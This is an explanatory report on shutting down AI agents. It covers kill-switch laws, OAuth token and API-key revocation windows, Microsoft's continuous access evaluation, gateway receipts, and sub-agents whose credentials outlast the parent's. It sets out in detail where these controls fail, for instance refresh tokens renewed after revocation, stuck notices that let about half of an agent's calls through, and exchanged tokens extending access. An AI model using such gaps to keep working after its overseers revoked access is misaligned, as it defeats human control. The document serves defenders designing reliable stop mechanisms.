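If a company leaves the decision to people, it has to choose them before anything goes wrong. The person who knows the agent best often depends on its work and may hesitate to stop it. A security officer has less reason to hesitate but may not know what else the shutdown will break. IT Brew notes that shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. If the only authorised administrator is asleep, the shutdown has to wait until someone phones and wakes her.

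Letting more people stop an agent saves time but leads to more mistaken stops. The switch could also be misused, for example by someone who steals an administrator's account and halts a company's purchasing. A company could reasonably let many people pause an agent but only a few restart or permanently disable it, since a short pause usually does less harm than a wrong restart.

The same trade-off applies when Control Room breaks down. Raj reports that it "fails closed", meaning that the engines refuse all requests if the service becomes unavailable. A job can't evade the switch by disabling the service, but a fault in that one service can halt research across the company. A hospital that used agents to schedule operations might reasonably choose differently.

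### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include certain uses of AI in hiring and credit. Once these rules apply, the people who oversee such a system must be able to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The article sets no time limit for detecting an anomaly or stopping the system. An agent that buys office supplies would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

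Reaching a "safe state" requires more than stopping. An agent that loses its credentials halfway through moving money between two accounts has stopped, but the money may have left one account without reaching the other. To meet this requirement, a designer has to decide at which points the agent can safely stop.

In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. A Senate bill announced in September 2026 proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems, IT Brew reports. California is only studying the idea. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports that an executive order of September 2026 directs a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced systems.

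The House bill applies to developers, so it wouldn't necessarily give a client a way to stop one purchasing agent. Even with a working switch, a developer could learn of a problem weeks late, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells tools for tracking agents, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" because companies use so many different models and agents. He advises companies to control the agents they run and to use ordinary cyber defences against everyone else's.

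### The hour before 10:00

In the invented case, suppose the purchasing agent places its first wrong order at 09:00 and the client's monitoring detects it immediately. If the client takes all the time OpenAI's timetable allows, the alert arrives at 09:30 and the client decides to stop the agent at 10:00. The bank accepted the payment order at 09:59, so a decision ten minutes earlier might have prevented the payment.

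The time to stop and the exposure both exclude this hour. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* reports speeds at which the agent would complete about eight and a half hours of human work in that time.

The client would also take time to notice the freelance buyer's mistakes, perhaps longer, since no software monitors her telephone calls. But she makes mistakes more slowly and may recognise one herself. If the client notices her errors after an eight-hour working day, it has to notice the agent's within about 56 minutes to limit the damage to the same amount of work. OpenAI's 60-minute timetable is slightly too slow for that, and checking the agent's orders once a day is far too slow.

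At 10:00 the client still has to choose what to cut. A switch like Okta's could leave the current token working until 10:40 unless the client also revoked the token. Blocking the agent at a gateway would stop its requests to its model if they pass through that gateway, but the token and the API key would both stay valid.

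## How long tokens and keys keep working after revocation

When the client revokes the purchasing agent's access token at 10:00, the authorization server can stop accepting it within moments. But the agent sends its orders to the supplier's ordering service, which may keep accepting the token for seconds, for minutes or until it expires at 10:40. The revocation window is the time from the instruction to revoke until the last request that a service accepts. Its length depends mostly on how the service checks credentials.

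### What happens when someone revokes a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard procedure. It is meant to let an application revoke its own tokens when a user logs out or uninstalls the application.

1. The application sends the token to the authorization server, together with its own identification. It can add a hint about whether this is an access token or a refresh token.
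2. The authorization server checks the identification and checks that it issued the token to that application. If either check fails, it refuses the request.
3. The authorization server invalidates the token. Depending on its settings, it may also invalidate other tokens that came from the same approval.
4. The authorization server returns a success code, and the application must stop using the token.

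A large authorization server runs on many machines, and a revocation may take time to reach all of them. Lodderstedt and colleagues call this the propagation delay. They ask developers to keep it short but set no limit.

None of the four steps in the procedure involves the resource server. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026), a proposed extension for AI agents, lists the lack of a standard way to notify resource servers as one of the procedure's shortcomings.

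The procedure also accepts requests only from the application that received the token, and an agent that has gone wrong can't be relied on to revoke its own access. A client would normally use the authorization server's administration page instead. The standard allows this but leaves the details to each server.

The success code is weak evidence that a token was revoked, because the authorization server returns the same code for an invalid token. If an engineer pastes in the token with one character missing, the server still returns the success code and the real token keeps working.

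### Why the refresh token has to go too

The standard requires authorization servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. Revoking a refresh token stops the agent from renewing its access. A server that can revoke access tokens should then also invalidate those that came from the same approval. If the server can't revoke access tokens, the agent's current one works until it expires.

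Revoking only the access token may not cut off the agent, because the authorization server doesn't have to revoke the matching refresh token as well. If the refresh token still works, the agent can exchange it for a new access token and carry on, perhaps after a single refused request. A client that wants to end access therefore has to revoke the refresh token or withdraw the whole approval.

Propagation delay can also extend an agent's access by longer than the delay itself. If one of the authorization server's machines keeps accepting the refresh token for ten seconds after the revocation order, the agent can obtain a new access token in that time that lasts a full hour. A client that expected access to end at 10:40 might then have to wait until just after 11:00. The client should allow for a full token lifetime unless it can rule out such a late renewal.

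### Tokens a service checks itself and tokens it looks up

Some access tokens are self-contained, meaning they carry the agent's permissions, an expiry time and a digital signature from the authorization server. The ordering service checks the signature and expiry time itself, without contacting the authorization server, so it will keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

Other access tokens, known as reference tokens, are random strings that contain no information. To find out what such a token permits, the ordering service has to look it up with the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard form for this lookup. The service sends the token with its own credentials, so that strangers can't use the lookup to guess valid tokens. The authorization server must check whether the token has expired or been revoked, and whether it is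 valid at that service. It replies that the token is active or inactive, and can add details such as the expiry time. A service can look up self-contained tokens in the same way, if the authorization server offers lookups for them.

A service that looks up every token on every request will refuse a revoked one as soon as the authorization server's answer changes. But Richer lets services reuse a stored answer for a while to save time and traffic. A service that stored "active" at 09:59 may still accept the token at 10:01, even if it was revoked at 10:00. The same weakness delays OpenAI's Control Room.

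Richer leaves the storage time to whoever designs the system, and suggests that highly sensitive services may want to store nothing at all.

### The longest possible window

Three quantities set the limit, all measured in time:

- *R* is the token's remaining life when the client orders the revocation.
- *P* is the propagation delay, from the order until every machine that answers lookups reports the token as inactive.
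- *C* is the cache lifetime, the longest time for which the resource server reuses a stored answer.

If the resource server checks tokens itself and receives no signal about revocations, the window can last for the whole of *R*. If it looks tokens up, the window lasts at most *P* + *C*, or *R* if that is shorter:

window ≤ min(*R*, *P* + *C*)

In the worst case, the resource server gets its last "active" answer just before *P* runs out and reuses it for the full time *C*. The formula covers only the period in which the service accepts requests, and a request accepted in that period may finish after it ends.

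In the invented case, *R* is 40 minutes. The table uses an assumed propagation delay of ten seconds and several assumed cache lifetimes. The last column uses the speeds from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*.

| How the ordering service checks the token | Longest window | Last possible order | Human work an agent could do in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By itself, with no signal | 40 minutes | 10:40:00 | 5 hours 42 minutes |
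| Lookup, nothing stored | 10 seconds | 10:00:10 | 1 minute 25 seconds |
| Lookup, one-minute cache | 1 minute 10 seconds | 10:01:10 | 10 minutes |
| Lookup, five-minute cache | 5 minutes 10 seconds | 10:05:10 | 44 minutes |
| Lookup, one-hour cache | 40 minutes | 10:40:00 | 5 hours 42 minutes |

If a service caches answers for an hour, looking up the token may not shorten the window and could even lengthen it. Richer forbids the service to reuse an answer after the token expires, but only if the answer includes the expiry time, which is optional. If that time is missing, the service could accept the agent's token until 11:00:10, twenty minutes after the token should have expired.

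The formula gives the maximum window, and a typical one is shorter. If the agent uses one service constantly, the stored answer will on average be halfway through its life when the client revokes the token, so a five-minute cache adds about two and a half minutes. The average gets closer to the maximum when the agent uses many services. With nine services whose five-minute caches start at unrelated times, the last cache to expire adds four and a half minutes on average.

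The freelance buyer's access lasts just as long, but she stops at 10:20, when she reads the stop-work order. If the ordering service checks tokens by itself, the agent can continue for another 20 minutes, because only the token's expiry stops it.

### Deleted API keys

For an API key, *R* is usually unlimited, so the window depends entirely on how fast the provider spreads the deletion across its own machines. Few providers publish that time. Leon measured Google's from the outside for the security vendor Aikido, which published the results in May 2026 as *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*.

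Leon's team ran ten trials over two days. In each, they created a Google API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a shortest time of nearly 8 minutes and a longest of nearly 23. Keys for Google's Gemini models, its maps and its BigQuery database behaved the same way.

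Access declined unevenly after deletion. One minute later, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another, probably because the deletion had reached some of Google's machines but not others. Even a 5% success rate is a problem when software retries after a refusal, as agents often do. A program making four attempts a second would get one request through about every five seconds.

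The result also depended on where the requests came from. The team repeated the test five times with machines in three regions. In one trial, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded in the first minute after deletion, compared with 60% from Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Leon couldn't explain the difference from outside Google's network. A client testing from the office may therefore see a key refused while an agent running elsewhere can still use it.

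Other Google credentials stop working much sooner after deletion. Service account keys, which programs use to identify themselves, stopped working in about five seconds, and a newer type of Gemini key in about a minute. Leon also cites an earlier finding that deleted keys at Amazon's cloud service kept working for about four seconds.

Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Leon understands Google's position to be that the delay is a known property of the system, not a security issue. That position has some merit, because Google lets updates spread gradually to keep its services fast worldwide. But the five-second figure suggests that Google can revoke a credential much faster when it builds the system that way. The results also contradict Google's deletion message, which states that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests".

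Aikido has a commercial interest in alarming findings, and it ran only ten trials. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* repeats the figures without an independent test. However, the method is simple enough for Google or anyone else to check, and Aikido spot-checked the result a few weeks later. The small sample is as likely to understate the delay as to exaggerate it. If conditions stay the same, an eleventh trial has about a one in 11 chance of outlasting all of the first ten. Leon advises users to treat a deletion as taking 30 minutes, which leaves a margin but is still a guess.

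If the purchasing agent's API key behaves like the Google keys that Aikido tested, it stops working between 10:08 and 10:23, and the client should plan for 10:30. If it behaves like a service account key, it stops working at about 10:00:05. The client gives the same command in both cases and may be unable to find out beforehand which delay applies.

*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard for revocable API keys, under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying" within sixty seconds of discovery. The old Google keys would miss that target by a wide margin if it required them to be dead. But a key that some machines already reject might count as "dying", even though an agent can still use it.

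### Short token lives and the price of an outage

The simplest way to limit the window is to issue access tokens that expire sooner. If every token lasts five minutes, *R* cannot exceed five minutes, even at a service that receives no revocation notices.

Shorter token lifetimes mean more renewals. If 10,000 agents use one-hour tokens, the authorization server handles about 10,000 renewals an hour. With five-minute tokens, it handles about 120,000. Looking up tokens can create more load, because the number of lookups grows with the number of requests. An agent that makes one request a second to one service causes 3,600 lookups an hour if the service doesn't cache the results, and about 60 if it caches them for one minute.

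Both methods also make every service depend on the authorization server. If that server goes down, agents can't renew their tokens and services can't check whether a token has been revoked. A service that can't check has to either refuse the request, as Control Room does, or accept the token anyway, which lets revoked tokens through.

The table shows how a one-hour outage of the authorization server would affect agents that are working normally, if their tokens expire at evenly spread times and services refuse any token they can't look up.

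| Design | Agents that lose access during the outage | Longest window with no revocation signal |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup on every request | All, at once | The propagation delay |
| Five-minute tokens | All, within five minutes | 5 minutes |
| One-hour tokens | Half after 30 minutes, all by the end | 1 hour |
| 28-hour tokens | About one in 28 | 28 hours |

The designs that revoke fastest are also the ones that an outage hurts most.

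Microsoft has tried shortening the life of its access tokens, which last an hour by default, but found that this made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risks. Its documentation calls the approach a "blunt object". Microsoft also doesn't offer lookups, which would check a token with the authorization server on every request. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a report from the security company ERNW, Microsoft considers that too much overhead at its scale.

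### Signals between providers

An authorization server can notify services when someone revokes access, so that they don't have to check every token with the server. The load then depends on the number of revocations, which are rare compared with agents' requests.

In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops identity standards, approved final specifications for such messages. One of them, the Shared Signals Framework, covers how one system sends signed security events to another. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, describe two ways of delivering these events. The sender can push each event as it happens, or the receiver can poll for new ones, which can delay them by up to one polling interval. In both cases the receiver acknowledges the events it gets.

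The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events themselves, such as a revoked session or a changed credential. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025) wrote *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* for "human or robotic users", so it can cover agents as well as people.

When a service receives a revocation signal and acts on it, the token keeps working only for as long as the signal takes to arrive. If the signal is lost, the token keeps working until it expires. This failure is harder to notice than a failed lookup because a service that receives no message has nothing to react to. Even an acknowledgement doesn't confirm that the token has stopped working. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) found in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that a receiver can store the event while the systems behind it keep accepting requests.

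Signals would also require the client's authorization server and the office supplier's ordering service to support the framework and set up a connection. The ordering service would then have to keep a record of each revocation until the affected tokens expire, and check incoming requests against it. Even two products that follow the standard may not exchange every event. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet a company's rules, but doesn't require a product to support all three.

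### Microsoft's version in practice

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation is a large working example of this approach. When an administrator revokes all of an account's refresh tokens, Microsoft's identity system, Entra, sends an event to services such as Exchange Online for email and SharePoint Online for documents. The next time an application presents an access token for that account, the service refuses it and directs the application back to Entra, which asks the user to sign in again. An agent using the account can't continue unless a person signs in for it.

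Other triggers include deleting or disabling an account and resetting its password. Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. With a 15-minute delay, the last order in the invented case would come at 10:15 instead of 10:40.

In ERNW's own tests, services mostly cut off access faster. The testers triggered an event, then tried the token every ten seconds until the service refused it. According to Insinuator, SharePoint Online and Microsoft Teams usually refused it within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange Online often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, a common entry point to Microsoft's services, took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Only rules about network location took effect instantly every time, because the service itself can check where a request comes from. The testers triggered each event only three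 times, so these figures are a rough guide and don't guarantee a speed.

The system's limited coverage is a bigger weakness than its speed. The testers obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services, and only 33 of those services, about 4.5%, supported the system. Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys, showed no sign of support. At a service that doesn't support the system, an access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator revokes the refresh tokens. However, an earlier tester, Fabian Bader, found that Graph sometimes refused ordinary tokens too once someone had disabled or deleted the account.

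The application also has to request the right kind of token, and Microsoft's own applications often requested ordinary ones. Outside companies have no public way to connect their services to the system, though they can get some indirect protection by routing traffic through a Microsoft network product. The office supplier's ordering service would therefore probably receive no signal.

Taking away one permission can be slower than taking away all of them. If the client wants the agent to keep reading the catalogue but stop ordering, an administrator might remove its account from the group of approved buyers. Microsoft warns that changes to groups and access policies may not take effect for up to a day, although it has cut the delay to two hours for some policy updates. For an immediate result, it advises administrators to revoke the account's sessions, which also interrupts the agent's reading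 of the catalogue.

With these signals in place, Microsoft lets some tokens last up to 28 hours. It argues that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security, because events rather than elapsed time now end access. Its documentation for Power Platform, a set of tools for building business applications, says Microsoft also expects services to be more resilient when tokens need fewer renewals. The outage table shows this advantage for 28-hour tokens.

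Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) objects that longer token lifetimes aren't necessarily good, which is a fair objection as long as some events produce no signal. Without a signal, a token issued at 10:00 would work until 14:00 the next day, long enough for an agent to do about 30 working days of human work. In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 supported services issued such long-lived tokens. An administrator can return their lifetime to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users have to sign in.

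### One order for every token

The standard procedure revokes tokens one at a time, but a client that suspects a serious problem may not know which tokens an agent holds. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposed a single request that a security tool or identity provider could send to an authorization server to revoke all of one user's tokens. The server would have to revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require a new sign-in before issuing more.

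This would save the time it takes to find each token, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten the time a token keeps working after revocation. Parecki makes revoking access tokens optional, because a server that issues self-contained tokens may not be able to withdraw them in practice. The success code means only that the process has begun. The server can send a second message when it finishes, but it doesn't have to.

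For self-contained tokens, Parecki points to another draft standard, in which the issuer publishes a compact list of token statuses that services can check. A service that downloaded the list every five minutes would refuse a revoked token within about five minutes of the updated list being published. The service would have to keep downloading the list even when nothing had changed, and its operator would have to decide what it should do if a download failed.

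An attacker who gained permission to send this request could lock out a company's users one after another, so Parecki recommends a separate, narrow permission for each system that may use it. A legitimate request could also cut off more than the client wants. If the purchasing agent works through an employee's account, revoking all of that account's tokens logs the employee out as well.

The proposal was Parecki's own draft, which lapsed in August 2026 without being adopted as a standard. A client that wants to revoke everything at once has to check whether its authorization server offers something similar.

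## How to tell that a revocation has taken effect everywhere

The client's screen may show "revoked" while another service still accepts the token. A client who relies on that status may stop watching the agent while the agent's orders are still going through.

Incomplete revocation is a particular risk when an agent reaches its tools through several gateways, which are programs that accept or refuse each call from an agent to a tool. Each gateway may keep its own copy of the agent's permission to save time, so a revocation has to change every copy.

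### Six stages from the order to the effect

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages, each of which can succeed while a later one fails.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No other system knows about it |
| Queued | The issuer's system has saved a signed notice to send | The notice may not arrive |
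| Acknowledged | The receiving system has replied that it got the notice | It may fail to save the notice |
| Stored | The receiver has verified and saved the notice | The gateways may not have the update |
| Enforced | Every gateway has switched to refusing the agent and sent a receipt | A call may have got through before the switch |
| No effect | No forbidden change has appeared during a stated period | A call may get through later, or at a gateway nobody listed |

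A revocation counts as complete only when the issuer has recorded it, every gateway enforces it, and no forbidden change has appeared during a stated period. Evidence of changes has to come from the files or databases themselves, because a faulty gateway might report that it refused a call and still let it through.

### Why an acknowledgement comes too early

A receiver normally acknowledges a revocation notice before enforcing it. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, is the standard for pushing security notices between systems. It says the receiver should reply as soon as it has checked and saved a notice, and do any further work afterwards, so that the sender doesn't have to wait. The notices "are not commands", and a receiver may ignore those that aren't relevant to it.

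The standard advises against resending a notice unless the sender suspects that delivery failed, and receivers must not count on getting a second copy. If an acknowledged notice gets stuck between the receiver and a gateway, the sender's records still show a successful delivery, so the sender has no reason to resend it.

Engineers knew about this problem long before AI agents. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, acknowledged every message it delivered. These acknowledgments were of little use to applications because they confirmed delivery but not whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the application at the other end could confirm that.

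Liu and colleagues prove that no check can reliably confirm a revocation if it looks only at the first four stages. Their proof compares two runs. In both, the issuer records the revocation and queues the notice, and the receiver acknowledges and stores it. In one run, the receiver then updates every gateway, and the gateways refuse all the agent's calls. In the other, the connection to one gateway fails, so that gateway keeps its old copy of the permission and lets a call through.

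A check that stops at storage has identical records for both runs, so it must give the same result for both. A result of "complete" is wrong for the run with the failed connection, while "not complete" fails to confirm the revocation that worked. Analyzing the same records more carefully wouldn't help.

The proof assumes that a gateway can miss an update and carry on as before. A different design could prevent this by making each gateway refuse all calls unless it has received a current list of revocations within the last 30 seconds. Thirty seconds after the receiver stores the notice and adds it to the list, every gateway would have either received the update or begun refusing all calls. A stored notice and a 30-second wait would then be good evidence that the revocation had taken effect everywhere, but a network fault would also stop agents that were working properly.

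Expiry gives a similar guarantee at every gateway that checks the time, as long as the agent can't renew its token.

### The experiment with eight gateways

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a notice gets stuck after it has been stored. They rented 16 machines from Amazon's cloud service and ran gateways on eight of them. The other eight included one running Keycloak, the open-source identity server that issued the revocations, and two receivers. Receiver A was responsible for updating four of the gateways, and receiver B for the other four.

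The team prepared 225 calls, each of which would create one file or one database row if it got through. They ran 30 blocks, each with a normal phase, a fault phase and a recovery phase. In every phase they revoked the agent's access and sent all 225 calls. They counted the files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' reports.

The fault introduced for the test blocked only receiver B's connection to its gateways. Receiver B could still get the notice from Keycloak, and the gateways could still receive calls and pass them on.

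| Phase | What receiver B did | Calls that took effect in each block | Total over 30 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Stored the notice and updated its gateways | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 |
| Fault | Stored the notice but couldn't update its gateways | 112 of 225 | 3,360 of 6,750 |
| Recovery | Updated its gateways after the team removed the fault | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 |

In every fault phase, receiver B acknowledged the notice as usual. Anyone looking only at the delivery records would have thought the revocation had succeeded, while almost half the calls were still going through. The team repeated the experiment on a second installation of 16 machines and got identical results.

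The share of calls that got through was 49.78% because the team had assigned 112 of the 225 calls to receiver B's gateways before the experiment began. If receiver B had been responsible for only one gateway, about 28 calls would have got through. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, and the identical results in all 60 blocks confirm that the setup behaves consistently, but neither measures how common such faults are in real companies.

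Keycloak delivered its notices correctly, so the failure wasn't a defect in Keycloak. The team wrote the receivers and gateways, so commercial products might behave differently. However, in a smaller test on one machine, an independently maintained program, Open Policy Agent, decided which calls to allow. When the team cut off updates to one of the program's two copies, 112 calls again took effect, so a quirk in the team's gateway code is a less likely explanation.

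### What a live agent did after revocation

The main experiment replayed a fixed list of calls, whereas an agent decides what to do next after seeing the result of its last call. After a refusal, it might give up or try another tool. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave an existing agent ten tasks involving files and databases. They revoked its access after its first tool call finished but before it saw the result, then waited for both receivers to confirm the notice. They ran each task twice with normal delivery and twice with the notice stuck at the receivers.

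When the notice was delivered normally, the agent made 31 further calls in 17 of the 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the notice got stuck, the agent made 344 further calls in 18 of the 20 runs. All of them went through, and they made 145 changes to files and databases.

The agent chose how many calls to make, and it tended to give up when the gateways refused it. It made about two further calls per run after normal revocation, compared with about 19 when its calls kept succeeding. These figures therefore don't mean that a failed update makes an agent 11 times as dangerous.

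The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, and completed only 4 of the study's 60 task runs correctly. Those 60 included runs in which the team didn't revoke the agent's access. A more capable agent might make fewer calls and get more done with each, so the study is weak evidence of how much damage a current agent would do.

In four of the 20 runs with the stuck notice, the agent still had access but made no lasting changes. It stopped before making another call in two of those runs, and its further calls in the other two had no lasting effect. A client that checked only for damage might have concluded that all four revocations had worked.

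### What a complete check can and can't confirm

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that collects receipts from the gateways and compares them with the changes it observes. It can report that a revocation is complete within the limits of the check, that some gateways haven't confirmed, that evidence of effects is missing, or that a forbidden call got through. A forbidden call still counts even if a receipt arrives later. Showing clients which of these four results applies would be more informative than showing only "revoked".

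The team also compared the monitor with simpler rules on eight scripted cases. The revocation was complete in only one of them. A rule that treated a revocation as complete once it was stored was wrong in seven cases, and a rule that waited for a receipt from every gateway was wrong in five. The full monitor made no mistakes, but this isn't strong evidence for it, because the team reused cases they had written to test it.

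Even a correct result covers only the gateways on the monitor's list, the calls it knows about and a finite period. Each of these limits can matter in practice:

- **Gateways.** Nobody will ask a forgotten gateway for a receipt. Forgotten credentials cause similar trouble, as Aqua Security found with Trivy, its tool for finding security flaws in software. After a break-in, the Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March 2026 but missed some. On 19 March an attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version. No AI agent was involved, but a client that forgets one of its agent's keys runs the same risk.
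- **Calls.** An agent chooses its calls as it goes, so nobody can list them in advance. For the live agent, the monitor could judge only the calls that the agent had actually made.
- **Time.** A quiet period proves little if the agent didn't try anything. In three of the runs with normal delivery, the agent made no further calls, and the monitor gave no verdict. An agent that runs a job every Monday may look safely cut off all week.

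A request that a gateway accepted before the revocation may also finish after it, and Zhu and Wang propose a separate proof that no such requests remain.

Processing the receipts is quick. In a test on one machine, the monitor took about four seconds to save receipts from 1,024 gateways. Getting the receipts may be much harder, especially from gateways that belong to other companies. The Model Context Protocol, the standard way of connecting agents to tools, doesn't provide the whole chain from revocation to receipt. Parecki's proposed completion notice would confirm that the authorization server had revoked the tokens, but not that every gateway was refusing them.

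Without receipts, a client can test a revoked credential itself by sending harmless requests, such as looking up a price. One refusal isn't enough. In Leon's tests of deleted Google keys, some requests failed while others still succeeded. If a share *q* of requests still succeeds, and each request reaches a random machine, the chance that *n* test requests all fail is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If 5% of requests made with a revoked key still succeed, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the problem. It takes 59 refusals in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, Leon's results suggest that a key refused in one region may still work in another.

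Liu and colleagues suggest that a client waiting for proof can reduce the risk by pausing the agent's new calls until the receipts arrive, checking each call directly with the issuer, or ending the affected tasks. Pausing would suit a purchasing agent, since an order for paper can usually wait a few minutes.

### A signed stop order isn't proof either

A client that ends a human subcontract also has difficulty confirming that work has stopped everywhere. The model termination letter in the FAR's *Contract Termination Forms and Formats* (2026) includes a form for the contractor to sign and return. The signature confirms only that the contractor received the notice on a certain date, so a contractor could sign it at head office while a crew at another site is still working.

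The letter covers stopping work separately, in much the same terms as the termination clause. It also requires the contractor to keep records of its compliance, including how much work it had completed by the effective date. These records can help settle a later dispute, but they don't show the government on the effective date whether every site has stopped.

The FAR's model settlement agreement has a closer equivalent to gateway receipts. The contractor certifies that each immediate subcontractor whose costs are part of the settlement has provided a certificate, and that those subcontractors have collected similar certificates from their own subcontractors. But the certificates cover leftover goods and materials, not when work stopped, and they may arrive many months after the termination.

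People can also receive an order and ignore it. In Washington, DC, a property owner's agents ignored seven stop-work orders, according to the Department of Buildings' *DOB Efforts Lead to Temporary Restraining Order Against Property Owner* (2024). The city imposed $47,493 in fines and eventually obtained a court order. The stop-work orders came from a regulator, not a client, but the case shows that delivering an order is weak evidence that an unwilling recipient has stopped.

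A client can often check that a human subcontractor has stopped work by visiting the site or phoning the foreman, but this is hard to do across 40 buildings. Gateways work better at large scale because they can send receipts within seconds and record every call. With these records, a client can have better proof that an agent has stopped than it would normally have for a human subcontractor. Without receipts, the client knows about as much as the government does when the signed form comes back.

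### The invented case at 10:01

Suppose the office supplier accepts revocation notices and runs its ordering service behind two gateways. The client revokes the purchasing agent's token at 10:00, and two seconds later the supplier's receiver stores and acknowledges the notice. The receiver updates one gateway but not the other, because its connection to the second has failed.

At 10:01 the client's screen shows that the supplier has received the notice. But one gateway missed the update, so it still accepts the agent's orders and can keep doing so until the token expires at 10:40. If the supplier sends the client a receipt from each gateway, the client can see within seconds that one is missing. Otherwise, the client can't be sure that the token has stopped working until 10:40.

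The API key at the cloud service has no expiry date, so the client can't be sure that it has stopped working just by waiting. The client has to rely on the provider's confirmation or on its own test requests, and a few refusals in a row wouldn't prove that the revocation has taken effect everywhere.

The freelance buyer replies to the stop-work order at 10:20, so the client knows she has read it. To find out whether her freight firm has also stopped, the client has to ask her or phone the firm.

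## Sub-agents that hold credentials of their own

Even if every gateway rejects the purchasing agent's token, the agents it engaged may keep working. Whether their access ends with the purchasing agent's depends on how they got it.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that sends 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software, each with an access token that lasts an hour. The operator notices that the coding agent has begun to introduce security flaws and shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep changing the software until their tokens expire.

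### Four kinds of downstream credential

| Credential | How the sub-agent gets it | What revoking the parent's credential does |
|---|---|---|
| Shared copy | The parent hands over its own token or key | Ends it, because it is the same credential |
| Exchanged token | An authorization server issues a new token on the strength of the parent's | Often nothing until the new token expires |
| Token narrowed offline | The parent adds restrictions to its own token without contacting the issuer | Ends it at any service that has learned of the revocation |
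| Independent credential | The sub-agent or its operator obtains it in its own name | Nothing |

A shared copy of a credential is the easiest to revoke, since one command cuts off every agent that holds it once the usual revocation window has passed. But the client can't cut off one sub-agent without stopping the others.

Macaroons are the best-known tokens that an agent can narrow offline. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions and a code that vouches for both. Suppose the purchasing agent wants a sub-agent to place only orders under $500. It adds that restriction to the list, computes a new code and passes on the result without the old code:

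new code = HMAC(old code, new restriction)

HMAC is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so the sub-agent can add restrictions but can't remove the $500 limit. The service starts from its own secret key, works through the list of restrictions and checks that it arrives at the same code.

A narrowed macaroon still carries the original's identifier, so a service that rejects that identifier also rejects every token narrowed from the original. This works well for cutting off an agent and all its sub-agents together. Cutting off one sub-agent is harder, because the issuer has no record of which narrowed tokens exist.

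Asor (2026) points out in *Agent Delegation Chain* that macaroons have another weakness, since every service that checks them has to hold the secret key that creates them. Biscuit, a similar format, avoids the shared secret but doesn't use the data formats common in OAuth systems. Asor proposes an OAuth-style alternative, and so does Niyikiza (2026) in *Attenuating Agent Tokens*.

A sub-agent's independent credential has no technical link to the parent agent's. For example, a sub-agent that compares freight prices may have had its own account at a freight broker before it worked for the client. The client can ask the sub-agent's operator to stop using the account but cannot revoke the credential.

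### What the token exchange standard promises

*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) sets out the standard way to exchange one token for another. The agent sends its token to the authorization server and can say which service the new token is for and what it should permit. The server checks the old token and issues a new one, often with narrower permissions. The agent can then give the new token to a sub-agent.

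In the standard, Jones and colleagues state that the exchange "does not create a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". The input token's expiry time may influence the output token's, but doesn't have to. They accept that passing on a revocation from one token to the other may be desirable, but leave this to whoever builds or runs the system.

Revoking the parent's token stops the parent from exchanging it for more tokens, because the authorization server must reject an invalid token. But tokens the parent obtained earlier can keep working, and they may outlast the parent's own. If the parent's token expires at 10:40 and the parent exchanges it at 10:39 for one that lasts an hour, the sub-agent has access until 11:39.

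The sub-agent might even renew its access by exchanging its own token for a fresh one before it expires. The standard lets the server refuse this but doesn't require it to. A server can prevent both problems by never letting a new token expire later than the one it came from.

Refresh tokens can extend a sub-agent's access even further. Jones and colleagues say that a server will typically not issue one in a token exchange, but they allow it where the application needs access "even when the original credential is no longer valid", for example because the user has signed out. This is useful for a report that runs overnight, but it deliberately lets the sub-agent keep its access after the parent has lost its own.

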